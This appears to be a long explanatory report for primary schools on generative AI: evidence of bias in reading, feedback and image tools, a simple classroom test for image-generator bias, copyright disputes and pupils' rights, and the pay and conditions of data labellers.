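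Los Alamos paused Amira partly because of doubts about its accuracy, according to Robbins. After a year with Amira, Albuquerque reported its best reading scores for first and second graders (ages 6 to 8) since at least 2021, but those scores don't show how particular groups did. New Mexico lawmakers have also pointed out that further training can change how a model performs (Romero, 2026, *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*). A fairness result for one version may not hold for the next, so schools should ask when each test was done and on which version.

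### Feedback and behaviour plans that change with the child

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four language models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders (about 13 to 14 years old) as a middle school English teacher would. They then asked again about the same essays, adding one sentence about the writer, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class."

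The models commented differently on the same essays depending on how the sentence described the writer. When it said that the writer was learning English, they concentrated on spelling and grammar and said less about the argument. Writers described as Hispanic got similar corrections, as if their ethnicity were evidence of poor English. Essays attributed to girls got warmer comments ("I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!"), and those attributed to boys got more requests for evidence. Writers described as Black, Asian or Hispanic received more praise and less substantial criticism than those described as white.

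To measure the change, the researchers listed the 20 words that most distinguished the comments for each group and counted how often they appeared. For English learners, the listed words rose from 4.9% to about 8.7% of the comments' main vocabulary. For Black pupils, they rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. I would rely on the comments themselves rather than these percentages, because the researchers chose the words that differed most and then measured the difference.

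Some of this might be good teaching, since a child who is learning English may well want help with grammar. But there is no reason for the feedback to concentrate on grammar if the model hasn't identified a grammar problem in her essay. The study didn't test whether pupils learned less from the altered comments, and it used essays by pupils older than primary age.

When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. This suggests that schools can remove most of the problem by leaving out labels, though models can also guess something about a writer from the writing. Katrina Sacurom, who teaches fifth graders (aged about 10 to 11) in Texas, already leaves them out. She told Sparks that she gives her AI writing coach a marking guide and a goal without identifying the child. For instance, a child who usually writes one to three sentences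 should reach four or five.

Names may matter more in plans for managing behaviour. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (August 2025) reported a test by Common Sense Media, which gave MagicSchool and Google's Gemini the same description of an aggressive pupil who struggled with reading. Fifty requests used names common among white Americans, and 50 used names common among Black Americans. The plans for Black-sounding names were more punitive overall. For Annie, Gemini recommended consistent positive reinforcement and responses that didn't escalate the situation. For Kareem, it recommended only setting clear expectations and teaching replacement behaviours.

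Google and MagicSchool both said they couldn't reproduce the result, so the size of the effect is in doubt, though Google switched off its shortcut for writing such plans while it did more testing. Not all the plans looked bad on their own, and a teacher writing one plan for one child would have nothing to compare it with. MagicSchool tells users to leave out pupils' names, which would help with bias and privacy, but a busy teacher may paste in a whole email from a parent. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises against using AI for behaviour plans, individual plans for disabled pupils or progress reports. I think that is right for behaviour plans, where a small difference in tone can affect how adults treat a child for months.

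### Newer models and biased teachers

Companies often reply that their newer models do better, and sometimes they do. For jobs held mostly by women, the newest Stable Diffusion version drew men 45% of the time, compared with 66% for the version before it. But it drew almost every pilot as a man, which earlier versions hadn't, and slightly more of the people it drew were white. In Gupta and Brown's small comparison across five jobs, an OpenAI generator drew men 68.5% of the time and the Stable Diffusion versions 84.5%.

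Speech recognition shows the same unevenness. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found that a large version of Whisper had a 9.6% rate of adding words that speakers with Indian accents hadn't said, over six times the rate of a smaller version. The newest systems it tested stayed at about 3% or below. The newest language models may give fairer feedback on essays, but the essay study didn't include them and better pictures aren't evidence of it, so the reply holds only for the versions and tasks that somebody has tested.

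Another reply is that teachers are biased too. Tan and colleagues review research showing that teachers, especially white teachers, tend to overpraise pupils from minorities and hold back criticism, and that they expect less of disabled pupils and English learners. The models may well have learned these biases from people. If a teacher shows the same biases when she marks by hand, a biased tool might leave her pupils no worse off, and one less biased than she is could even help them.

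The reply is weaker for accents. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) found that the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with speakers' first languages, while human listeners showed no such bias. Those listeners were experts, but a class teacher has the advantage of hearing the same child talk every day.

A school can compare its own tool with its own staff without settling whether such tools discriminate in general. Two teachers could listen to the same 20 children read, including ten who speak another language at home, and mark the errors separately before seeing the software's score. If the teachers disagree with each other on about three words in 100 for both groups, but the software's marking differs from theirs on three for one group and eight for the other, the software is more likely to be the problem. The teachers can mark as the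 children read, so the school needn't keep recordings. A test of 20 children will reveal only a large difference, but that would be the most urgent reason to drop the tool.

### The 20-picture check

Image generators are easier to test. A teacher types "a picture of a scientist" in a new conversation, notes whether the picture shows a man or a woman, and repeats this until she has 20 pictures. She starts a new conversation each time because earlier pictures might influence later ones. She also keeps the wording the same, since Gupta and Brown found that small changes in wording altered the proportion of men, and that this effect was larger in newer versions.

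If the generator were equally likely to show a man or a woman, each picture would be like a coin toss. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, 6,196 contain 16 or more heads, so 16 or more men would appear in about 0.6% of sets of 20 pictures. The chance of 16 or more of either sex is twice that, about 1.2%. A teacher who counts 17 men can fairly conclude that this generator is not equally likely to show men and women when given this request.

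She can conclude much less from a count of 12 or 13. The table gives the chance of getting at least 16 men from generators with different tendencies to show them.

| Men the generator draws in the long run | Chance of 16 or more men in 20 pictures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 67% | 15% |
| 82% | 72% |
| 99% | Almost certain |

The check is good at catching the worst Stable Diffusion versions but not a generator that draws two men for every woman. Five classes could catch that generator more often by pooling their results. Getting 63 or more men in 100 pictures would be about as unlikely by chance as getting 16 or more in 20, and a generator that drew men two times in three would reach 63 about 80% of the time.

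Even a clear result doesn't show whether the cause was the data, the labelling or something the company added later. Equal numbers of men and women aren't always the right comparison, because 16 men in 20 would match the real proportion for physicists. Counting skin colour is harder still, since the class would first have to decide whether to compare the pictures with their school, their country or the world. A class that tests 20 jobs also has about a one in five chance of getting at least one alarming result even if the generator is unbiased.

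Another advantage for primary schools is that the teacher can run the check from the front of the class while pupils keep the tally. Nine-year-olds can predict the result, draw the bar chart and argue about what would be fair, without anyone needing an account.

### Who already has AI at home

A school can also treat children unequally by not providing generative AI, if other children get it elsewhere. Hashem, Esnaashari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children*, surveyed 780 British children aged 8 to 12 and their parents in November 2024. They found that 52% of private-school pupils had used generative AI, compared with 18% of state-school pupils. Someone in the household used it in 61% of families in the higher social grades and 44% of families in the lower ones.

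The overall figure for children was 22%, so private-school pupils can have made up only about an eighth of the sample, or some 90 children. The 52% for private-school pupils could easily be ten points out, but the gap is too large to be due to sampling alone. The gap may well have changed since 2024. Use also rises with age. In *Primary School Students' Awareness of the Ethical Aspects of Using Artificial Intelligence*, Oreški, Oreški and Ružić (2025) found that 57.8% of 301 pupils in grades 5 to 8 (about 11 to 14) at two Croatian schools already used AI for homework.

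This is the best evidence for the argument that a ban harms poorer children. If generative AI helps children learn, a ban gives richer pupils an advantage, because they keep using it at home with parents who know how it works. If an open chatbot mostly does their homework for them, as the trials with teenagers suggest it can, richer pupils may lose out. Nobody has shown which is true at primary age.

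Giving every child an account does not close the gap either, since the children who used theirs in the American reading trials were more likely to be high achievers already. A school that wants to help the pupils with the least access at home would have to give them an adult's time as well as an account.

Access isn't always an advantage, either. Among the British children who used generative AI, 37% of those with additional learning needs used it to chat and keep themselves company, compared with 22% of the others, and 39% asked it for advice on something personal, compared with 16%. Because these children already have the technology, even a school that keeps AI out of its lessons has good reason to ask them what they use it for.

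## Settling the copyright questions

The copyright dispute is mostly about people outside the school, including some whose books are in its library. It also affects pupils, who own the copyright in what they write and draw.

When a parent says that AI is built on stolen books, the discussion often mixes up three questions. The first is whether companies could lawfully, or fairly, train models on writers' and artists' work without asking. The second is whether a particular answer or picture from the software can infringe copyright. The third is what a school or company may do with pupils' own work. A school directly controls only the pictures it publishes and the pupils' stories it uploads.

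### Copying books to train a model

A company has to copy books and pictures to train a model on them. Copyright gives the owner control over copying, so a company that does this without permission breaks the law unless an exception applies.

American companies rely on fair use, which a judge decides by weighing the purpose of the copying, its effect on the market for the original and other factors. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections, but copyright owners can opt out for commercial uses. UK law has no explicit exception for commercial mining, as Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap* notes.

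AI companies argue that a model learns patterns from books, much as a reader does, without replacing them. Authors reply that nobody asked or paid them, and that the product competes with their work. Two American judges disagreed about this in June 2025, both using children as the example. William Alsup, hearing a case against Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, wrote that the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Two days later Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected the comparison because no child can produce countless competing books in almost no time. Chhabria still ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence that their sales would suffer.

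### Why children's authors are in the argument

Jacqueline Woodson, who writes novels and picture books for children, was one of the authors who sued Meta. Children's books are unusually vulnerable to being memorised by a model because many are short. A picture book may have only a few hundred words, which fans can copy onto a web page in full, and a model is most likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data.

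Copyright protects a drawing but not a style, so an image generator can draw a mouse in a living illustrator's style without infringing any one picture. The illustrator's clearest legal complaint is therefore about the copies the company made to train the generator. Illustrators also fear for their income, because a teacher who needs a pirate for a worksheet can now generate one.

### Where the court cases stand

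The biggest payment so far came from a settlement, which sets no precedent. Alsup had held that companies may train on books they bought legally but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had downloaded its copies from pirate libraries and agreed to pay $1.5 billion. That is about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

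The settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, so it pays nothing for a British picture book that was never registered there. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), the publisher normally takes half if the publishing contract is still in force. A picture book's author and illustrator may have to share the rest. Bloomsbury, which publishes the Harry Potter books in Britain, has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million. By early September 2026 there were three appeals, which could delay payment.

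That month a US appeals court upheld a finding that a developer's copying of protected material to build training data was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The developer, Ross Intelligence, had used material from Thomson Reuters' legal database to build a rival legal search tool. That tool wasn't generative, and chatbot companies will argue that their products compete less directly with the books they copied. The ruling also doesn't bind the Californian courts hearing many of the other cases.

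In Britain, Getty Images, a picture library, accused Stability AI of training its Stable Diffusion image generator on Getty's pictures without permission. Getty dropped that claim during the case because the training had no sufficient link to the UK. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that UK copyright law won't reach companies that train their models abroad.

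Getty also argued that Stability had in effect imported an infringing copy by offering the finished model in Britain. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, finding that the model "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" (quoted in DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights*, 2025). Getty then went to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal will not settle whether training a model on copyrighted works is infringement, because Getty has withdrawn that claim.

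A court in Munich takes the opposite view of what a model contains. In November 2025 it ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which collects fees for German songwriters, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known songs and could reproduce them in response to simple prompts. The court has since ruled for GEMA against Suno, a music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared a model to a JPEG picture file, which loses some detail but is still a copy. The court also found that Suno had got round YouTube's restrictions on downloading, and that Suno's training in the United States was unlawful.

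| Case | Was it lawful to train without permission? | Does the model contain copies? | Did its outputs infringe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors v Anthropic (US) | Yes for books it bought, no for pirated copies | Not decided | Not decided |
| Thomson Reuters v Ross (US) | No | Not decided | Not decided |
| Getty v Stability AI (UK) | Not decided | No | Not decided |
| GEMA v OpenAI (Germany) | Not where the model memorised the songs | Yes | Yes |
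| GEMA v Suno (Germany) | No | Yes | Yes |

A head teacher can't tell from these cases whether ChatGPT or Gemini was lawfully trained. That depends on how the company got each work, where it made the copies and whether anyone can get the model to reproduce the work. The last point could matter most for picture books, since their whole text is little longer than a song's lyrics.

### What the UK government plans

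The British government first proposed to let companies train AI on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Most people who answered its consultation rejected this, according to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option", Computer Weekly reported in *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The other options were to leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, or allow data mining with no opt-out.

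For now the law stays as it is, and neither side likes it. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* warns that the current law may be limiting growth. Creators complain that they can't enforce their rights when they don't know which works a company used. More than 10,000 people signed a petition to make developers disclose this (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*), and the government replied in August that it would look at best practice on transparency. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

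Collective licensing is one possible solution, and schools already use it. England's Department for Education pays for a licence that lets state schools photocopy extracts from books, and collecting societies pass the money on to authors and illustrators. Dinenage discusses the role collective licensing could play in an interview with ALCS, one of these societies, titled *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026). A similar scheme for AI would pay people when their work is used for training, without a separate deal for every book. It would not satisfy an illustrator who doesn't want a company to use her drawings at any price.

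### When a picture or story infringes

An output can infringe copyright if it reproduces a substantial part of a particular work, however the company trained the model. When the class suggests ideas for a dragon while the teacher types, a request for green scales and three tails is unlikely to produce a copy of anyone's work. But if a child asks for Toothless from *How to Train Your Dragon* and the generator draws him, the picture may well infringe, because copyright can protect a character's appearance.

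Courts have not agreed on who is responsible when AI output infringes copyright. Stability argued that any infringing picture would be the user's fault. The Munich court held OpenAI liable for the song lyrics because ordinary requests could produce them. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested Google could be liable for Gemini's responses if they infringe copyright. The judges don't have to follow this advice. No British court has decided the point. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty dropped its complaint about outputs after Stability blocked the requests that produced them.

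Schools can infringe copyright too. Forbes Solicitors' *Key takeaways on Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in Education* warns them about secondary infringement, which broadly means dealing in an infringing copy that someone else made, when you know or have reason to believe that it infringes. The risk is small if a teacher shows Toothless the dragon on a classroom screen for ten minutes. UK law also lets teachers make fair use of a work to illustrate a lesson, as long as they credit it where they can. The risk grows if the school puts Toothless on its website or on tea towels for the summer fair.

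### Who owns a seven-year-old's story

A child owns the copyright in a story as soon as she writes it down, whatever her age and without registering it. The October 2023 version of the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* says that pupils' original content probably includes anything that shows working out or goes beyond multiple-choice questions, so even a three-sentence story would probably count.

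The guidance forbids schools to let anyone train a generative model on pupils' original work without consent, unless an exemption to copyright applies. If the pupil is under 18, a parent or guardian must consent. The school can't consent on their behalf, even though it can often authorise a company to process the same child's data. England's product safety standards set the same expectation for suppliers, and also cover the use of pupils' work to develop or improve a product. They add that a teacher's employer probably owns what she writes for work. A school could therefore let a company train on its staff's worksheets, but would normally need parents' consent before letting it train on the children's stories.

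Families seem to want this protection. In the Department for Education's *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education*, parents and pupils agreed that they should have enough information to decide whether a company uses pupils' work and data to improve its tools.

### Thirty stories for feedback

Suppose a teacher uploads 30 stories by eight-year-olds to a chatbot for help commenting on them. The model doesn't learn from a story just by commenting on it, so the copyright question is whether the company keeps the stories and trains on them later.

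If a teacher uploads 30 children's stories for feedback through a free personal account that trains on users' conversations, she needs permission from all 30 families, because she is allowing the children's work to train a model. If only 24 agree, she can upload those 24 stories and has to comment on the other six herself. Some tools let users opt out of training, but a school that relies on this depends on every teacher finding the setting.

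If the contract for a school's AI account rules out AI training and product improvement, the school doesn't need parents' permission for training. Muckle LLP, a law firm, notes that schools must still comply with data protection law as well as copyright law, and that the Department for Education advises against putting personal data into AI tools.

Copyright and privacy need separate checks. Deleting the names from a child's story helps with privacy, but the child still owns the copyright. A parent who lets a company train on a story about a dragon hasn't necessarily agreed to share one about Dad moving out, which could identify the family even without names.

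She could avoid most of this by reading the stories herself, noticing that a dozen of them switch between past and present tense, and asking the chatbot for an exercise on tenses. No child's work would then leave the school. If she has already uploaded the stories to the wrong account, she should tell the school, delete the conversation and ask the company to delete its copies, preferably before it trains on them.

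### Lawful but unfair, unlawful but not the school's offence

A company can have a licence and still treat artists badly. In June 2026 Getty signed a deal that lets OpenAI display its pictures, and Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, asks what the deal means for the fair treatment of artists. The National Education Union, Britain's largest teachers' union, says in *Artificial intelligence concerns* that media companies and publishers have not always consulted workers before signing such partnerships. A photographer whose library sells access to her work may object as strongly as one whose pictures a company took without permission. Her dispute would then be partly with the library, and a court ruling that upheld the deal wouldn't settle it.

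But a school is not necessarily liable when a developer breaks the law. A school that sends a request to Gemini doesn't hold the model or any of the books that Google copied, and none of the rulings above went against a school. A school's own legal risk comes from what it uploads and publishes. Some teachers would still refuse to benefit from what they see as theft, a moral objection that a legal opinion can't resolve.

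### What a school can do

A school can ask suppliers what they trained on and whether they paid for it, since a reply that they comply with the law doesn't answer the second question. It has some choice of picture tools. Adobe, for example, trained its Firefly image generator mainly on its own library of stock pictures, although some contributors complained that they had never expected this use. The choice is much narrower for text, because the main chatbots were trained on vast amounts of web text, only part of it licensed. If the school is considering a restricted tool, it should also ask about the general model the tool is built on. The EU requires makers of such models to publish a summary of their training data, which British schools can read too.

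The contract should say that the company won't use pupils' work to train or improve its products, and that this also binds any firm whose model those products use. It should also say who pays if an output infringes someone's copyright. Some companies promise to cover such claims for their business customers, and a school should check that the promise extends to education accounts.

In class, teachers can name the author and illustrator whenever they use a page from a book, and say when they have used AI, as the UK government's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools* advises. Pupils may need to practise this. In a survey by Oreški and colleagues, only 36.5% of Croatian pupils aged about 11 to 14 thought it unacceptable to copy AI answers into homework. A label saying "made with an image generator" can't credit the artists whose pictures trained the generator,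 because nobody can list them.

Younger pupils can start with their own work. A teacher could ask a class of nine-year-olds to write rules for a stranger who wants to use their stories: whether he must ask, what he must pay, whether he may change the ending, and whether he must keep their names on the cover.

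## Counting the human labour

An illustrator can sue a company that trained its model on her drawings, but copyright law doesn't help the person in Nairobi who labelled them, the copywriter whose clients now use ChatGPT, or the teacher who fears that software will take over the best parts of her job. Opponents of AI in schools often mention these three workers together. But the evidence on labellers is far better than on writers, and a school has much more power over its own teachers' work than over anybody else's.

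### What data labellers do

Labellers work at every stage of making a model. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, describes people who collect, clean and mark up text, pictures and recordings, for example by outlining each object in a photograph. Once the company has trained the model, a rater might read two of its explanations of why leaves fall and choose the better one. Companies keep needing raters because models drift and users make new kinds of request.

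Some labellers read and mark abusive material, such as descriptions of child abuse, so that companies can build filters to block it. In January 2023 TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had outsourced such work to Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour, a case that the National Education Union cites in its objections to AI. Primary schools have a particular stake in this work because a chatbot needs such filters to be safe for a seven-year-old.

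In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025), Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, describes spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes without any mental health support.

### Who employs them

AI companies rarely employ labellers directly. Silva found in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 intermediaries in total. Some are outsourcing firms with offices and employees, such as Sama in Nairobi. Others are online platforms that pay remote workers by the task, and only if the client accepts the work.

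*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that outsourcing lets AI companies benefit from the work without setting wages or managing anyone. Google and Meta have both told courts that they were not the employers. Yet a client's decisions quickly affect the workers. After American raters on the model now called Gemini campaigned for better pay, their hourly rate rose from $10 to $14.50. About a year later, Google ended its contract with Appen, the intermediary, saying that it wanted to work more efficiently. In 2025, another intermediary, GlobalLogic, fired people working on Gemini who had complained about pay and conditions, according to media reports that Silva cites.

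### Pay, contracts and distress

Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford and a Berlin institute, made the most thorough assessment of a single employer. Sama, the firm in TIME's report, invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023. Fairwork first gave it zero out of ten, then five after Sama promised changes. Two years later Fairwork lowered the score to three, because it could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 promises.

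Sama paid its workers on time and above the legal minimum, but less than a living wage by independent estimates that include a worker's dependants. Its lowest Kenyan salary works out at about $1.40 an hour for a 40-hour week. It gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years, and workers waited unpaid between contracts. Workers told Fairwork they were afraid to complain. Sama would not allow a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found its 32 interviewees through unions, researchers and a public call. This may have attracted unhappier workers, though the findings on pay and contract terms don't depend on the interviews.

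Other evidence comes from small surveys and news reports. In WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, six in ten found the work mentally exhausting. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers 160 workers in the United States, most of whom were not paid while they waited for tasks. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* describes hiring over WhatsApp without contracts. At the high end of pay, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites rates that Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements.

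| Workers | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyans hired over WhatsApp | As little as $5.42 for a shift of up to 12 hours | The Decoder |
| Kenyan data workers, 2026 | About $170 a month for women and $200 for men, from their main employer | WageIndicator |
| Sama's lowest-paid staff in Kenya, 2025 | $238 a month | Fairwork |
| American data workers | Median of $15 an hour | Communications Workers of America |
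| American lawyers who train models, 2026 | Up to $400 an hour | PYMNTS |

The evidence of psychological harm is strong for people who moderate social media and more limited for people who train chatbots. GIZ lists anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among those who see violent or abusive material. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) surveyed 81 workers, 78 of them content moderators. The same firms often do both jobs, so the harm probably extends to labellers who sort abusive text, but the evidence has little bearing on those who do work such as outlining bicycles in images.

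Some labellers have been children. In 2023 WIRED had a Pakistani worker poll 96 people in a chat group for one platform, and about a fifth said they were under 18, though one chat group can't show how common this is. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* describes a 2024 project on Appen that offered workers in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico between $2 and $20 for ten videos of a child doing things like kicking a ball or blowing out candles. Appen did not answer questions about the project's purpose or client.

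### What has changed since 2023

AI companies now pay much more for expertise. A feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), explains that ratings from non-specialists had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough. Companies therefore began paying professionals to write detailed standards for a good answer in their own fields. Mercor, an American company that supplies this work, pays about 30,000 of them, including doctors, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

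This is a real improvement for the people who get the work, but the low-paid jobs still exist. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) found Kenyans still doing underpaid training and moderation in March 2026. Specialists also get little security. Mercor hired a writer called Katya, had her install monitoring software and never told her whose AI she was training. The project stopped two days after she started.

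Labellers have also organised. Kenya's Data Labelers Association has 1,100 members and is working with government ministries to draft a code of conduct for employers that includes sick and maternity leave. CloudFactory, an outsourcing firm, now offers contracts of three to six months on new projects. Workers at Covalen, which serves Meta in Dublin, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better pay. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports the launch of Data Workers United, a network that plans a global congress in autumn 2027.

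In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work, with rules on pay, safety and social security (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). The treaty covers data work, but countries must still ratify it and write it into their own law (Garcia, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, 2026). It will probably do less for employees of outsourcing firms such as Sama, whose main problems are low salaries and short contracts.

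In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which labelling services they had used for their models. Workers often can't say either, because they have signed non-disclosure agreements.

### Writers and illustrators

Katya's earlier career is an example of the harm to creative workers. She struggled as a freelance journalist and moved into content marketing, but AI then automated much of that work. Now companies pay people like her to teach models to do it better. Futurism quotes a video editor, Katie Williams, who jokes that she is training AI to take her job. Such stories show that some people have lost work, but not how many or whether AI was the main reason.

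The Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed about 800 people in early 2024. About a quarter of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and over a third said it had reduced the value of their income. These figures are uncertain because people who had lost work were more likely to respond, and illustrators seldom learn why a publisher didn't hire them.

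The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork, an online job market, before and after ChatGPT's release, instead of relying on workers' explanations. After the release, freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT, such as writing and copy-editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, compared with the others. AI is therefore a likely cause, at least on that site in those first months. Models have improved a lot since then, so the losses may well be larger now. Neither study measures the effect on people who write and draw for children.

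A school's effect on illustrators' work depends on what it would have used instead of AI. A teacher who generates a pirate for a worksheet would otherwise have used free clip art, so no illustrator loses a commission. But if the publisher of the school's reading books replaces its illustrators with an image generator, several lose work. A school that wants to support illustrators can ask its publishers who drew the pictures, and keep paying authors and illustrators to visit.

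### Teachers: relief or replacement

Teachers are the only one of these groups that the school employs. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers for about an hour each in an American district that had encouraged them to use AI. Nine taught elementary pupils at least part of the time. The district's technology director sent the invitations, so the group probably included a higher share of keen AI users than a typical staffroom.

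Many teachers described AI as a relief. One said it had cut her stress "like 80 fold" because it gave her something to think with when she was exhausted. Another, who described an 80-hour week, thought of AI as an assistant for the bureaucratic parts. But the three teachers the paper quotes on burnout all taught pupils aged about 11 or over. One elementary teacher said she had too little planning time to learn a new tool, and another gave up when she had to keep rewording her requests. A third, who taught disabled children with whiteboards and books, had found AI poor at writing the simple texts that beginners can sound out.

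The teachers also worried about what they would lose. "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?" one asked. Most responded by setting limits, such as rewriting AI's first drafts in their own voice, or letting it suggest feedback but marking the work themselves.

These limits protect an experienced teacher better than a new one. Someone who has taught fractions 20 times can tell that an AI lesson plan moves too fast. A new teacher learns this partly by planning lessons that go wrong, and she may never learn it if she always starts from the chatbot's plan. In the Turkish trial, pupils of weaker teachers lost ground after their teachers got a chatbot. That is consistent with this worry, though the trial lasted only a semester and didn't measure teachers' skills. A school could ask new teachers to plan some lessons each week without AI.

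Schools seem unlikely to replace primary teachers entirely, because six-year-olds need an adult in the room. A more realistic danger is that a school replaces a qualified teacher with a lower-paid adult who supervises software. One high school teacher in the study planned to have an AI avatar teach during the teacher's absences, so that the substitute would only have to press play. The American reading trials are a warning for primary schools, because helpers who supervised the platform without teaching got children to use it more but didn't raise their reading scores.

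Other work can also take up the time teachers save. The 25 minutes a week that science teachers in England saved would be no relief if the head teacher filled them with another meeting.

Teachers' unions have tried to influence how schools adopt AI as well as criticising it. The American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million partnership with AI companies to train about 400,000 educators. Its members may get better training, but the union now has a financial tie to companies whose products some members fear. The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, adopted a policy in 2024 that educators must remain at the centre of education. Britain's National Education Union puts more weight on data labellers and artists in its published concerns, which is unusual for a union whose own members' jobs are also in question.

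### Whether a school's use adds to labellers' work

The labelling used to train Gemini is already done, so answering another pupil's question takes no more of a labeller's time, whereas sewing another school sweatshirt takes more of a garment worker's. In that sense, a class that uses Gemini is less directly responsible for the labelling than a class in new sweatshirts is for the sewing.

But schools have some link to this work, because their money and custom help to pay for the next model, which will need more labelling. Raters may also read users' conversations. On her second project, Katya judged real chats, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. A contract that bars the company from using pupils' conversations to improve its products should also keep those conversations from raters.

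Schools also increase the demand for the most distressing work when they insist on safer products, because better filters for children need more examples of what to block. Few schools would give up the filters, so the sensible response is to ask how the supplier treats the people who make them.

### Better lost or better paid

Many labellers want their jobs improved rather than cut. When Meta ended its contract with Sama, more than 1,000 Kenyans lost their work. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that employers elsewhere don't value his experience. Data Workers United campaigns for pay, protection and respect. Labellers haven't generally asked schools to boycott AI for their sake.

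That doesn't make the present conditions acceptable. People with few alternatives will accept bad work, and the fact that they prefer it to unemployment is little evidence of whether a very rich industry could pay more. A school may also refuse to use generative AI because it doesn't want to benefit from mistreatment, whether or not refusing helps anyone. This is a coherent moral position, but it gives less reason to expect any change in Nairobi.

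Some of the work should end. Nobody should have to read accounts of abuse all day without support, and children shouldn't do it at all. But the workers would need another source of income. WIRED's *Underage Workers Are Training AI* describes a boy from a poor family who joined a labelling site through a friend and could earn $1 to $2 an hour, when the national minimum wage was about $0.26. He needed the work even more once the pandemic began.

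### Uniforms, tablets and the same standard

Supporters can reasonably ask why a school that never checked who sewed its sweatshirts or assembled its tablets should start with chatbots. GIZ compares data work with the global clothing industry, where profits also end up far from the workers. Checking only chatbots would be inconsistent, but a school can fix that by checking its clothing and tablets too.

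There are two fair reasons to treat buying AI differently from buying clothes. Children need clothes, but a primary school can do without a chatbot. Clothes buyers can also choose cotton with an established fair-trade label, while comparable labels for AI are new and rare. Tablets are a harder case for opponents of AI, because a school that rejects AI over labour but buys a class set of tablets is still buying from a long supply chain.

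### What to ask a supplier

Fairwork's principles cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and a school can turn them into questions:

- Which companies label data or rate answers for this product, and in which countries?
- What is the lowest hourly rate, counting time spent waiting, training and correcting work, and is it a living wage?
- How long are the contracts, and what happens to workers between them?
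- What limits and counselling do people who see abusive material get?
- How does the company check workers' ages?
- Can workers join a union and speak publicly about their conditions?
- Do raters ever see pupils' conversations?

The maker of a restricted tool may not know who labelled data for the general model underneath or what they earned, but it should know this about its own labellers. Amira Learning, for instance, used people to mark children's reading, and a school can ask it for both details. Developers who hire labellers through Amazon's cloud marketplace should also expect to be asked how the vendors treat their workers. Amazon checks those vendors for security and signed non-disclosure agreements, but there is no sign that it checks this.

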